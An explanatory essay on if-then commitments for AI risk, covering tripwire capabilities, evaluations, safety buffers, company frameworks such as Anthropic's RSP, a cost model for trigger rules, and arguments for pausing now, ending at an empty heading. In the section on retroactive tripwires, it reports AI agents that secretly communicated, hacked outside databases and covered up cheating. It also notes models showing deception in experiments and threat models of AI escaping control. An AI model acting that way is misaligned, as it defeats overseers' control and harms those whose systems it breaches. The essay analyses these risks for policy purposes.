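# If-then commitments for AI: restrictions triggered by measured capabilities

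## What an if-then commitment is

An if-then commitment is a rule, set in advance, that if an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, then specified safeguards or restrictions must be in place. If they are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or building it further, until they are. Several AI companies have included such rules in their published policies since 2023. Regulators could in principle enforce the same rules.

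If-then commitments are attractive because nobody knows when, or whether, models will become able to do catastrophic harm. Limits imposed today would restrict models that cannot do such harm. Waiting avoids this and keeps options open while more information arrives, a benefit economists call quasi-option value. But a developer that simply waits will have to decide when it has already built an expensive model and rivals are close behind. An if-then commitment is an attempt to decide on restrictions now but apply them only if models develop the dangerous capabilities.

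Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they are remote. The first group can expect real safeguards soon, and the second can expect little burden beyond testing. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he worked on early versions of the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted it. His paper is still the clearest account of how the parts of an if-then commitment fit together.

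### One rule taken apart

His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one that could cause mass casualties, and very few of them want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging messages, photographs and video. If a model could provide the same coaching, anyone with access to it could get an expert's help.

That ability is the tripwire capability. Karnofsky describes it as the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he assumes the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience, and he takes "substantial" to mean something like more than 10 percent. He leaves "catastrophic" open, but uses the losses from Covid-19 as a reference point. These details matter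 because a rule about a well-funded team of recent PhDs, instead of a novice, would cover a different danger and call for different tests and stronger safeguards.

Many worrying capabilities would make poor tripwires. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) says that a tripwire capability should have a plausible route to harm, and that the harm should be large, with either a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. Fraud does not meet the scale requirement, in his view, because banks would react to the first incidents and improve their detection before losses grew very large. His six candidates are helping a novice with a chemical or biological weapon, helping a state weapons programme, making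 persuasion far cheaper, helping a state's cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research.

Nobody can observe a tripwire capability directly. To settle the weapons question, evaluators would have to recruit determined, reasonably talented people without expertise, give them basic equipment, public sources and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacks the model. That experiment would be too dangerous to run, so evaluators use substitutes.

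The nearest substitute keeps the human participants and the laboratory but replaces the weapon with something harmless, such as a pathogen that poses similar technical problems and does not spread between people. This is slow and expensive. In another design, a human expert stands in for a future model, and only one of two groups of novices can message the expert. This shows where novices get stuck, though it doesn't measure an actual model. The transcripts can also supply material for automated tests, such as asking a model to diagnose a problem from a participant's photograph of work in progress. Sets of questions about chemistry and biology are among the cheapest tests, and were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote.

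Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on a question set would very probably fail as a coach. A high score is only weak evidence that the model could coach, so once models do well on the questions, the developer needs a harder test. Karnofsky suggests specifying "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the tripwire capability, but no practical test would be left to show this, and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

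The trigger for the "then" part is therefore a measured result, or an official finding, that stands in for the tripwire capability. Its reliability depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. A model may score badly because the testers prompted it badly. Different instructions, extra training on the task or access to software tools may bring out abilities that the first attempt missed, and a determined user or someone who stole the model could make the same improvements later. For this reason, OpenAI promised in its first framework to test versions of a model specially trained for the misuse in question, with the safeguards off. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if its training data included similar problems, because the model may repeat answers it could not have worked out.

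A trigger set exactly at the dangerous level would also come too late. Developers train models in large steps, and thorough tests take time, so a model could pass that level between one test and the next. The remedy is a buffer, which means setting the trigger some distance below the level judged dangerous. Under Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, the company would test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that multiplies growth in computing power by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. If a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, it has at most four times the effective compute by the next. The dangerous level lies at six times, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover training that continues while the evaluators work. This calculation assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and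 that the dangerous level is known.

Karnofsky's "then" part has two requirements. First, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the weapons advice out of it. Protections include training the model to refuse, monitoring for harmful requests and trying to remove the dangerous knowledge. A red team (people hired to break these protections) checks whether they hold. Second, the developer must store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This security is needed because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. For the same reason, companies that publish their weights for anyone to download face a problem. Karnofsky sees a case for barring such releases above the tripwire, but he has not settled the question because open models also bring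 large benefits.

If the developer cannot meet these requirements, it should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. A company can also delay at its own discretion. In late 2026, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei described this as a proactive step that no safety incident had prompted. An if-then commitment is supposed to remove that discretion by requiring a delay when a test result triggers it, whether or not the company wants one.

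### Compute, capability and risk as triggers

A rule could hang on something other than capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the options.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it places extra duties on the provider, including model evaluations and cybersecurity. A developer knows this figure before training starts and can measure it easily. But it is a weak indicator of what the model can do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

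Risk thresholds are defined by what people care about, the probability and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". An AI equivalent might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. But that probability is hard to estimate, because there is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to work out a rate. A company that must stay under a numerical limit also has a reason to produce low estimates.

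If-then commitments usually rely on capability thresholds, which are a compromise between thresholds based on computation and thresholds based on risk. A capability is more closely tied to harm than the amount of computation is, and evaluators can test it more easily than they can estimate a risk. But it is still a proxy for risk. The same ability to give weapons advice is more dangerous when many people want to misuse it, and less dangerous when suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first choose a tolerable level of risk, then trace the routes from capability to harm, and set the threshold at the capability where the risk would pass that level. When they wrote, companies mostly seemed to ask whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. According to the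 February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), company frameworks typically still lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Capability thresholds therefore depend largely on expert judgement.

### Frameworks and safety levels

If-then commitments usually appear in a developer's frontier safety framework, a longer document that describes how the developer will test, monitor and control its most advanced models. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. They also cover internal procedures, such as who signs off and which results go to the board. The "then" parts vary greatly in strength. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, Meta's framework prohibits releasing a model at its "high" level and requires development to stop at "critical". NVIDIA's framework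 scores models from 1 to 5, and the top score requires a detailed risk assessment, which an independent committee must approve.

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. For its first two and a half years it used AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered models with no significant catastrophic risk, ASL-2 covered those with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 covered those that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. Each level also required a set of safeguards. ASL-3 required strong protections against misuse and security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. If a model crossed a capability threshold, it had to meet the next level's requirements,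 so the levels formed a series of if-then commitments. By May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy allowed some delay. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were in place.

### From the first policy to those now in force

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The second major version (Anthropic, 2024) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A month after the first policy, about two dozen academics, including Bengio and Hinton, called on the major AI companies to lay out "if-then commitments" in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). These would state the specific safety measures a company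 would take if specific red-line capabilities appeared in its systems. The academics wanted the commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and saw them as a stopgap until regulation arrived. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had its own framework by mid-2024.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks naming the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company could define its thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or by other factors, so signing did not commit anyone to Karnofsky's version. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 inventory lists published frameworks from twelve of the signatories: Amazon,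 Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. During 2025, several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because the models had triggered early warning tests, or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

That inventory lists version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.0 of Google's and version 1.1 of Meta's, any of which may have changed since. It also lists RSP 2.2, which Anthropic replaced the same month. The latest known RSP, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be in force. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that the company was still working on goals set under version 3 on 19 October. In November, the Swedish news site Techkoll summarized a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Techkoll's article, *Anthropic har aktiverat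 en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), was written by AI and is weak evidence.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps Karnofsky's example almost intact. It has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons, and the company says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for such models. Elsewhere, the policy turns much of the earlier tiered system into public goals and recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company that wrote the first of these policies loosened its terms less than three years later, as capabilities approached the levels the rules were written for. The value of if-then commitments therefore depends on whether a rule that demands nothing of the developer until the trigger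 is reached can still bind the developer afterward.

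## The case for committing now and restricting later

The idea that waiting has a value of its own comes from the economics of land preservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered an authority that can develop a natural area now or decide later, when it will know more about what each use is worth. Development is permanent. An authority that simply compares the average benefits of the two uses will develop too readily, because it ignores the value of keeping the choice open. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and even an authority that is indifferent to risk should count it.

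Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. His *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average, and then plans as if the averages were certain, will choose the irreversible option too often. Michael Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, pinned down what the extra value consists of. Suppose the authority has left the land alone, and write D and P for the later benefits of developing and preserving it. If the authority learns nothing in the meantime, it can only pick the use with the higher average. If it learns the true benefits first, it can pick the better use in every case. Quasi-option value is the difference between these expected returns:

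Quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The difference is never negative, because the authority can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if nothing the authority could learn would change its choice. The definition also requires that the choice still be open when the information arrives. A survey of rare birds is worth little to the authority after the land has been bulldozed. Anyone who wants to wait before restricting AI is therefore betting that evidence of danger will arrive while a restriction can still help.

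### Permanent mistakes in both directions

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, only development was permanent, so quasi-option value favoured leaving the land alone. With AI, acting early and acting late could both do lasting damage, so quasi-option value alone doesn't settle whether a government should act early or wait.

The damage from acting late is easier to see. Nobody can reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic, or recall a model's weights after a thief has copied them or a company has published them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) also raises the possibility that people permanently lose control of autonomous AI systems. Such systems might copy themselves across servers around the world, as computer worms do, and gain money and influence until human intervention no longer worked.

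Acting early has different drawbacks. If a restriction delays a useful medicine by two years, lifting it later can't undo the harm to patients who needed the medicine during that time. A restriction may also be hard to lift, because a short pause can become a lasting ban without anyone deciding that it should. A badly designed restriction could leave the world worse off than before. Suppose a law stopped large training runs but allowed chip production and research on algorithms to continue. When the law lapsed, developers could use the accumulated chips and algorithms to make a sudden jump in capabilities. If only some countries took part, researchers and investment might move to the others and stay there.

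Restricting AI development also affects how much researchers learn. In the land problem, information about the forest's value arrives whatever the authority does. But much of what researchers know about the dangers of AI comes from studying actual models, so a halt to building more capable ones would also slow the evidence that was supposed to guide the decision. Restricting early therefore gives up some of the information that would show whether the restriction was right. Waiting for that information while continuing to build brings danger along with the evidence, whereas an authority can leave a forest alone for a year and lose little.

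The two kinds of damage are still not equal. A government can usually end a pause, with some political difficulty, and most of the delayed benefits then arrive late. A large enough catastrophe cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues hold that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". Their claim is about preparation, though, which burdens a developer much less than restriction does. A company can build better tests and stronger security without holding back any models. An if-then commitment takes advantage of this difference by having the developer prepare now and accept restrictions only if the danger appears.

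### What a trigger rule costs

A small model with eight quantities shows when that bargain is a good one. The values below are invented to illustrate how the quantities interact, and nobody has measured them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the danger arrives | 0.2 |
| C | Cost of restriction | 10 |
| L | Loss if the danger arrives and nothing stops it | 100 |
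| k | Cost of preparation | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that the test detects the danger | 0.9 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm when there is no danger | 0.1 |
| r | Chance that the response comes in time | 0.9 |
| h | Chance that the developer honours the rule | 1 |

The expected cost of the rule is:

k + p[s·h·C + (1 − s·r·h)L] + (1 − p)f·h·C

The developer incurs k in every case. The bracketed part covers the cases in which the danger is real. In those cases, the cost of restriction arises if the test detects the danger and the developer honours the rule. The rule prevents the loss only if the response is also in time, so the loss still happens with probability 1 − s·r·h. The last term is the cost of restricting harmless models after a false alarm.

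Restricting now means a loss of 10 whether or not the danger arrives, on the generous assumption that it prevents the harm completely. Never restricting means an expected loss of 0.2 × 100, or 20. If the test, the response and the developer were all perfect, the rule would mean an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.5. Leaving aside the 0.5 for preparation, the expected loss with perfect information is 2. The best anyone could do without that information is 10. The difference of 8 is the quasi-option value of waiting in this example.

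Real tests and responses capture only part of it. With the values in the table, the bracket comes to 9 for restriction plus 19 for the losses that get through, and a fifth of 28 is 5.6. False alarms add 0.8 and preparation 0.5, for a total of 6.9. That still beats restricting now, but the advantage is fragile:

| Policy | s | r | h | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | – | – | – | 10.0 |
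| Never restrict | – | – | – | 20.0 |
| Rule with perfect parts and no false alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rule with good parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Rule with a poor test | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 11.7 |
| Rule with a slow response | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 14.1 |
| Rule that the developer honours half the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.7 |
| Rule with three fairly good parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12.2 |

(The false-alarm rate is 0.1 in the last five rows.)

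One weak part is enough to make the rule worse than restricting now. If each of the other values stays the same, detection has to stay above about 71 percent, the chance of a timely response above about 73 percent, and the chance that the developer honours the rule above about 77 percent. The bottom row is more worrying because no single part looks weak. Detection, response and compliance each work 80 percent of the time, but the rule needs all three to work at once. The chance of that is only about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the rule fails to prevent nearly half of the expected loss.

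False alarms matter much less. The false-alarm rate could rise from 10 percent to almost 49 percent before the rule with good parts did no better than restricting now. At these values, one percentage point of extra detection is worth two points of extra false alarms. This tradeoff is the reason for a buffer. A larger buffer catches more real dangers but also stops more harmless models, and as long as L is much larger than C, the extra detection justifies a good many extra false alarms.

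A developer that responds late may pay for the restriction and still suffer the loss. If the response always came too late, the rule would cost 23.1, more than never restricting at all.

The result also depends heavily on L. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, restricting now would still cost 10, and the rule with good parts would cost about 41. To compete, the rule would need a combined chance of about 97 percent of detecting the danger and responding in time. Someone considering human extinction will set L higher still, and for that person almost any chance that the rule fails is too large. Some of the model's assumptions also favor early restriction. It assigns restriction the same cost whenever it begins, although a restriction that starts years earlier probably lasts longer and costs more. It also assumes that an early restriction works perfectly, with every country and company obeying.

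### Why commit at all

A policy of waiting for evidence does not obviously need a promise. A perfectly rational decision-maker would gain nothing from committing now if next year she had the same aims, knew at least as much, and could put any safeguard in place immediately. If a test result showed real danger, she would restrict without having promised to. If it were a false alarm, she could look more closely and carry on, while a binding rule would force her to stop.

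The case for commitment must therefore rest on how real companies and governments differ from her. One difference is that they cannot act instantly. Security strong enough to keep out a capable thief can take years to build, and a company has to hire the people long before it knows whether it will need them. In the model, spending k early raises r. A company could spend early under a sensible plan, without promising anything, but plans for a danger that may never come are easy to postpone when there is a product to ship. A published rule gives the security team something to point to when it asks for money.

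The people who decide later may also want something different from what the people who decide now want, which economists call time inconsistency. Incentives are already poor, because a company that restricts its own model bears most of C, while a catastrophe falls mostly on everybody else. In the example, a company that expected to bear a twentieth of L would lose 5 from a catastrophe and 10 from restricting its model, so it would carry on even if it were certain of the danger. A rule can help here only if breaking it would hurt the company.

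Binding the later decision-maker takes away useful discretion, and the model gives a rough estimate of its value. A developer who could recognise and ignore every false alarm would save 0.8. But if that developer also dismissed more than about 6 percent of real warnings, the extra losses would outweigh the saving. The argument for a fixed rule therefore holds even if developers are not reckless, provided that commercial pressure would lead them to misjudge roughly that share of real warnings.

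The remaining difference is that a single decision-maker has no one to bargain with, while companies, legislators and researchers have to reach agreement despite estimating p very differently. A rule that sets what must happen once AI reaches a given capability lets them agree on the response before they agree on when, or whether, AI will reach it.

### Agreement without a shared forecast

Advocates in 2023 and 2024 put most weight on agreement. Karnofsky listed compromise between people with short and long timelines as the first benefit of an if-then commitment. In the model, when detection, response and compliance are all reliable, the rule has an expected loss of 1.5 + 27p, where p is the chance of danger. That is lower than the loss from either never restricting or restricting now for anyone who puts p between about 2 and 31 percent, so a person at 3 percent and a person at 30 percent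 should both prefer the rule. When detection, response and compliance each work only four times in five, the range narrows to between about 3 and 16 percent. The compromise therefore depends on the quality of the tests and safeguards, and people who distrust those have less reason to accept it.

Karnofsky hoped for a similar effect in the debate over open models. He wanted people to ask which capabilities would make a release too dangerous, and how a developer would test for them, instead of arguing about whether such models were good or bad in general.

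Bengio and colleagues applied the argument to governments. In their paper, the *Science* version of the academics' 2023 appeal, they call for measures that would prepare society for sudden breakthroughs and still be politically feasible while people disagree about timelines. They propose policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would take effect without new legislation if progress is fast, and relax if it is slow.

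They apply the same reasoning to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already make them. The burden of proof would fall on the developer and would grow with the system's capabilities, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe than that a powerful one is. A sceptic who expects AI to remain limited can accept this rule because they would expect it to be rarely onerous.

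Their proposal is much more demanding than the voluntary commitments they wanted as a stopgap. It calls for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit those systems' autonomy in important roles, require security that can withstand state hackers, and halt development in response to worrying capabilities. Governments should build these powers now, before they are needed. Because tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability, the proposal also calls for a large safety margin in any decision that relies on a model being below a red line, though better tests would allow a smaller margin.

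The most ambitious version is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in *TIME* in November 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Otto, 2024) presents it as a way past the objections to an immediate worldwide pause, which the activist group PauseAI wants to establish by treaty. Many people find a pause politically unpalatable because human-level AI may still be far away and today's systems do a lot of good. But a single breakthrough could put human-level AI within a few months of training, which is too little time to negotiate a treaty, so Otto argues that countries should agree on the terms beforehand.

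Under the treaty, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide how close was too close, since they know how to evaluate models and are independent of the companies. Work on narrow systems, such as those for modelling the climate or finding medicines, could continue. Work on more general systems could also continue if the developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which Otto gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. Once the most powerful countries had signed, each would have reason to check on the others and to stop anyone else from building uncontrollable AI.

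The 0.002 percent figure means one chance in 50,000 each year, which would be very hard to demonstrate. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate partly from the records of pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for the loss of control over an AI system. If regulators took the figure literally, they might never approve a general system above the trigger, and the exception would do little to soften the halt.

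Readers found other weak points when Otto posted the article on a forum. One complained that its headline promised a solution while the proposal left the safety institutes to work out the crucial detail, the point at which to stop. Otto changed the title and conceded that others would have to fill in a lot. The missing detail is a real limit on this kind of agreement. Countries may find it easy to sign a rule with an undefined trigger because they have put off the part they disagree about.

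Another reader objected to Otto's hope in the people around Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election. Some politicians take powerful AI seriously because they want the United States to build it before China does. They may agree with the advocates about how soon it is coming but draw the opposite conclusion. Otto accepted the distinction but thought that awareness of powerful AI was often a first step towards concern about its risks. An if-then rule is a compromise between people who disagree about timing, and it offers much less to people who disagree about who should build powerful AI first.

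### Preparation and a trial run for regulation

Karnofsky's other arguments concern how a commitment benefits the organisation that makes it. His financial interest is relevant to how much weight they deserve. He disclosed financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is Anthropic's president. Both companies had already published frameworks of the kind he was recommending, and both had an interest in oversight that required little of them at the time.

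A commitment helps a company plan what to prepare and roughly by when. If its forecasters estimate when models will have the tripwire capability, it can work out what security and misuse protections it must have by then and assign staff accordingly. As evidence, Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time. This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and the company would probably have hired some of those people anyway. Still, a commitment could plausibly prompt such preparation before any model reaches a trigger, which would bring some benefit even if the company later broke its promise.

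Commitments also help the people who design tests. There are thousands of things they could measure about a model, and a commitment focuses them on whether the model is close to the tripwire. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would compete on safeguards, because the company with the best protections would be free to release the most capable models. He called this a "race to the top".

He thought the larger benefit would come from practice. Nobody in 2024 knew how to write a good regulation for dangerous capabilities, and companies could try out rules, find the faults and revise them much faster than a legislature could. In the timetable he sketched, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish commitments over the next one or two years. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and policymakers could turn the practices that had worked into law, perhaps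 as soon as about two years after he wrote. Until then, he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe specific if-then commitments.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* supports voluntary policies on the same expectation, that they will make effective regulation more likely. Its author would have significant reservations if they made it harder. A published policy lets outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, and gives them something definite to argue about and press for. The author also acknowledges that even very good policies would leave some risk. A lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce it further, but would be hard to achieve and have major drawbacks.

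Political attention to AI was unusually high in 2023, and critics feared that a government under pressure to act could point to the companies' promises and do no more. Supporters replied that if there was real political demand for strict rules, legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. Without that demand, they argued, it would still help to have companies on record saying that some conditions justify stopping.

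Neither side has clearly been proved right. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice asks its signatories for something similar. Both clearly derive from the companies' policies. But they let developers set their own thresholds, so they are much weaker than the strict outside regulation that Karnofsky thought the framework would eventually need. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) is disappointed by how little interest there is in such regulation, and favours fewer fixed commitments and more flexibility.

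### The limits that advocates accepted

Karnofsky raised many of the objections critics later made in his own 2024 paper. He described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that the current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. If extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, he wrote, nobody should assume that the commitments would be ready to contain them. The argument that companies could learn by trial and error therefore depended on having time to learn, but the commitments were meant to be useful to people who doubted there would be time.

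He also thought the method suited only some dangers, and worked best where prevention is possible and important, as with a small number of discrete catastrophes. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may be too hard to foresee, and people may handle it better by watching for it and reacting. The worst risks might also be ones nobody had yet thought of. He answered that different dangers often call for the same safeguards. Secure storage of an AI's weights helps against terrorists and foreign spies, and probably against some threats nobody has listed. In the model, part of k is worth spending even if the developer has chosen the wrong tripwire.

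The last difficulty Karnofsky discussed was that companies that keep their commitments would lose the lead to less careful rivals that race ahead. He suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if someone outside the system was close to building more capable models. He quoted wording from METR under which a company in that position would first exhaust its other options. If it then continued, it would openly tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. He hoped this situation was not imminent, because in 2024 the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in commitments of this kind. He expected that to change as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to produce and more developers could reach them, so he thought voluntary commitments would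 not be enough in the long run.

### Would a pause in 2023 have been better?

Thousands of people signed calls for a pause in 2023. Supporters of conditional rules argue that if governments had imposed one worldwide, it would have prevented very little catastrophic harm, because the models of the following year or two turned out not to be capable of it. It would also have kept researchers from studying the more capable models that came next, and the rest of the world from learning what such systems can do. On this view, a pause would have been worth much more later, at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one should happen.

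The claim about the harm avoided is fairly strong but narrow. No AI-enabled catastrophe happened in 2024 or 2025, so a pause in those years would not have prevented one. But not everyone who wanted early restrictions expected a disaster within two years. Some wanted a first pause because it would have made later ones easier to impose, and the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence about whether they were right. The claim about learning is harder to check because it requires guessing what researchers would have discovered with the models they already had.

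The comparison between a pause in 2023 and a pause at the trigger also assumes that the later pause would definitely happen, which corresponds to h = 1 in the model. That pause was never certain, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that would have called for it.

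## The case for restricting now

Many people who want immediate restrictions accept most of the reasoning behind if-then commitments, but doubt there is still time to wait for a trigger. The basic argument of *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, whose author works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, is that developers need enough time for safety work at each stage. A rule that requires little until a model is nearly dangerous lets developers spend the earlier stages making models more capable.

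### Tripwires written after the fact

One argument for acting now applies the if-then method to the past. Suppose a cautious person in 2020 had written a rule to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deception, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both, at least in experiments. Supporters of "retroactive" if-then commitments say that developers should act as if they had signed such a rule and pause now, at least until safety researchers agree on the right precautions and developers have put them in place. Even if a model has only come close to one of the old milestones, supporters say developers should stop because it might be dangerous.

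One real problem with waiting is that people get used to each new ability, so a milestone that would have alarmed them in 2020 can look ordinary by the time a model passes it. Writing the rule beforehand is supposed to prevent this. But anyone who now tries to list the milestones a cautious person would have chosen in 2020 already knows which ones models have passed. That person might equally have chosen a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help, and that condition would look unmet. The proposed response is also open-ended, because safety researchers may never agree on what precautions are enough.

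"What looks like deception" would be a poor tripwire by Karnofsky's standards because it doesn't specify how harm would occur or on what scale. A weak model that lies in a contrived test would trigger it, and so would a powerful one that hides its work from engineers. People also disagree about how to interpret such behavior. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it still sees cause for concern. A tripwire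 worded as "breaks into another company's systems without permission" would have avoided that dispute.

Passing these tripwires without a catastrophe counts against them, but less than it may seem, because a tripwire with a buffer is supposed to come before the danger. Suppose someone thinks a milestone is equally likely to mean nothing or to mark the start of a period with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe each year. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability that the milestone mattered falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent, and after three years it is still about 34 percent. Someone who had expected disaster within months should lower their estimate much more.

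A better test is a threshold that a developer wrote in advance. Anthropic's RSP has one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. In late 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. However, METR's range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3 times, and it would be hard to call a speed-up of 1.3 times dramatic.

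Some developers did respond when models passed earlier warning signs. Several added safeguards in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. But *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released Astra even though its outside testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. Both the pause and the release were at OpenAI's discretion, which if-then commitments were meant to remove.

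### Blocking models until someone shows they are safe

One popular proposal for slowing AI down relies on safety cases. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model would not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks this is the wrong way to slow development at present.

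Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that AI companies should not wait for a warning before slowing down, even if they had a magic box that always knew whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A thief could steal a company's algorithms and build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never deployed one. Stopping may also take longer than expected, so companies should start before the danger is imminent. Giving something up now would show other countries that a company is serious, while they have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. If companies wait and then pause suddenly, there may be too little time left to negotiate an international pause.

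Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, or keep a pause going too long.

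These objections lead to different conclusions. If auditors insisted on proof that nobody can supply, safety cases would produce an immediate halt, which is close to what Westover wants. The argument therefore depends on the prediction that auditors will accept less than proof. OpenAI's release of Astra makes that prediction more believable, although those testers had no power to block the release.

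### Capping research compute

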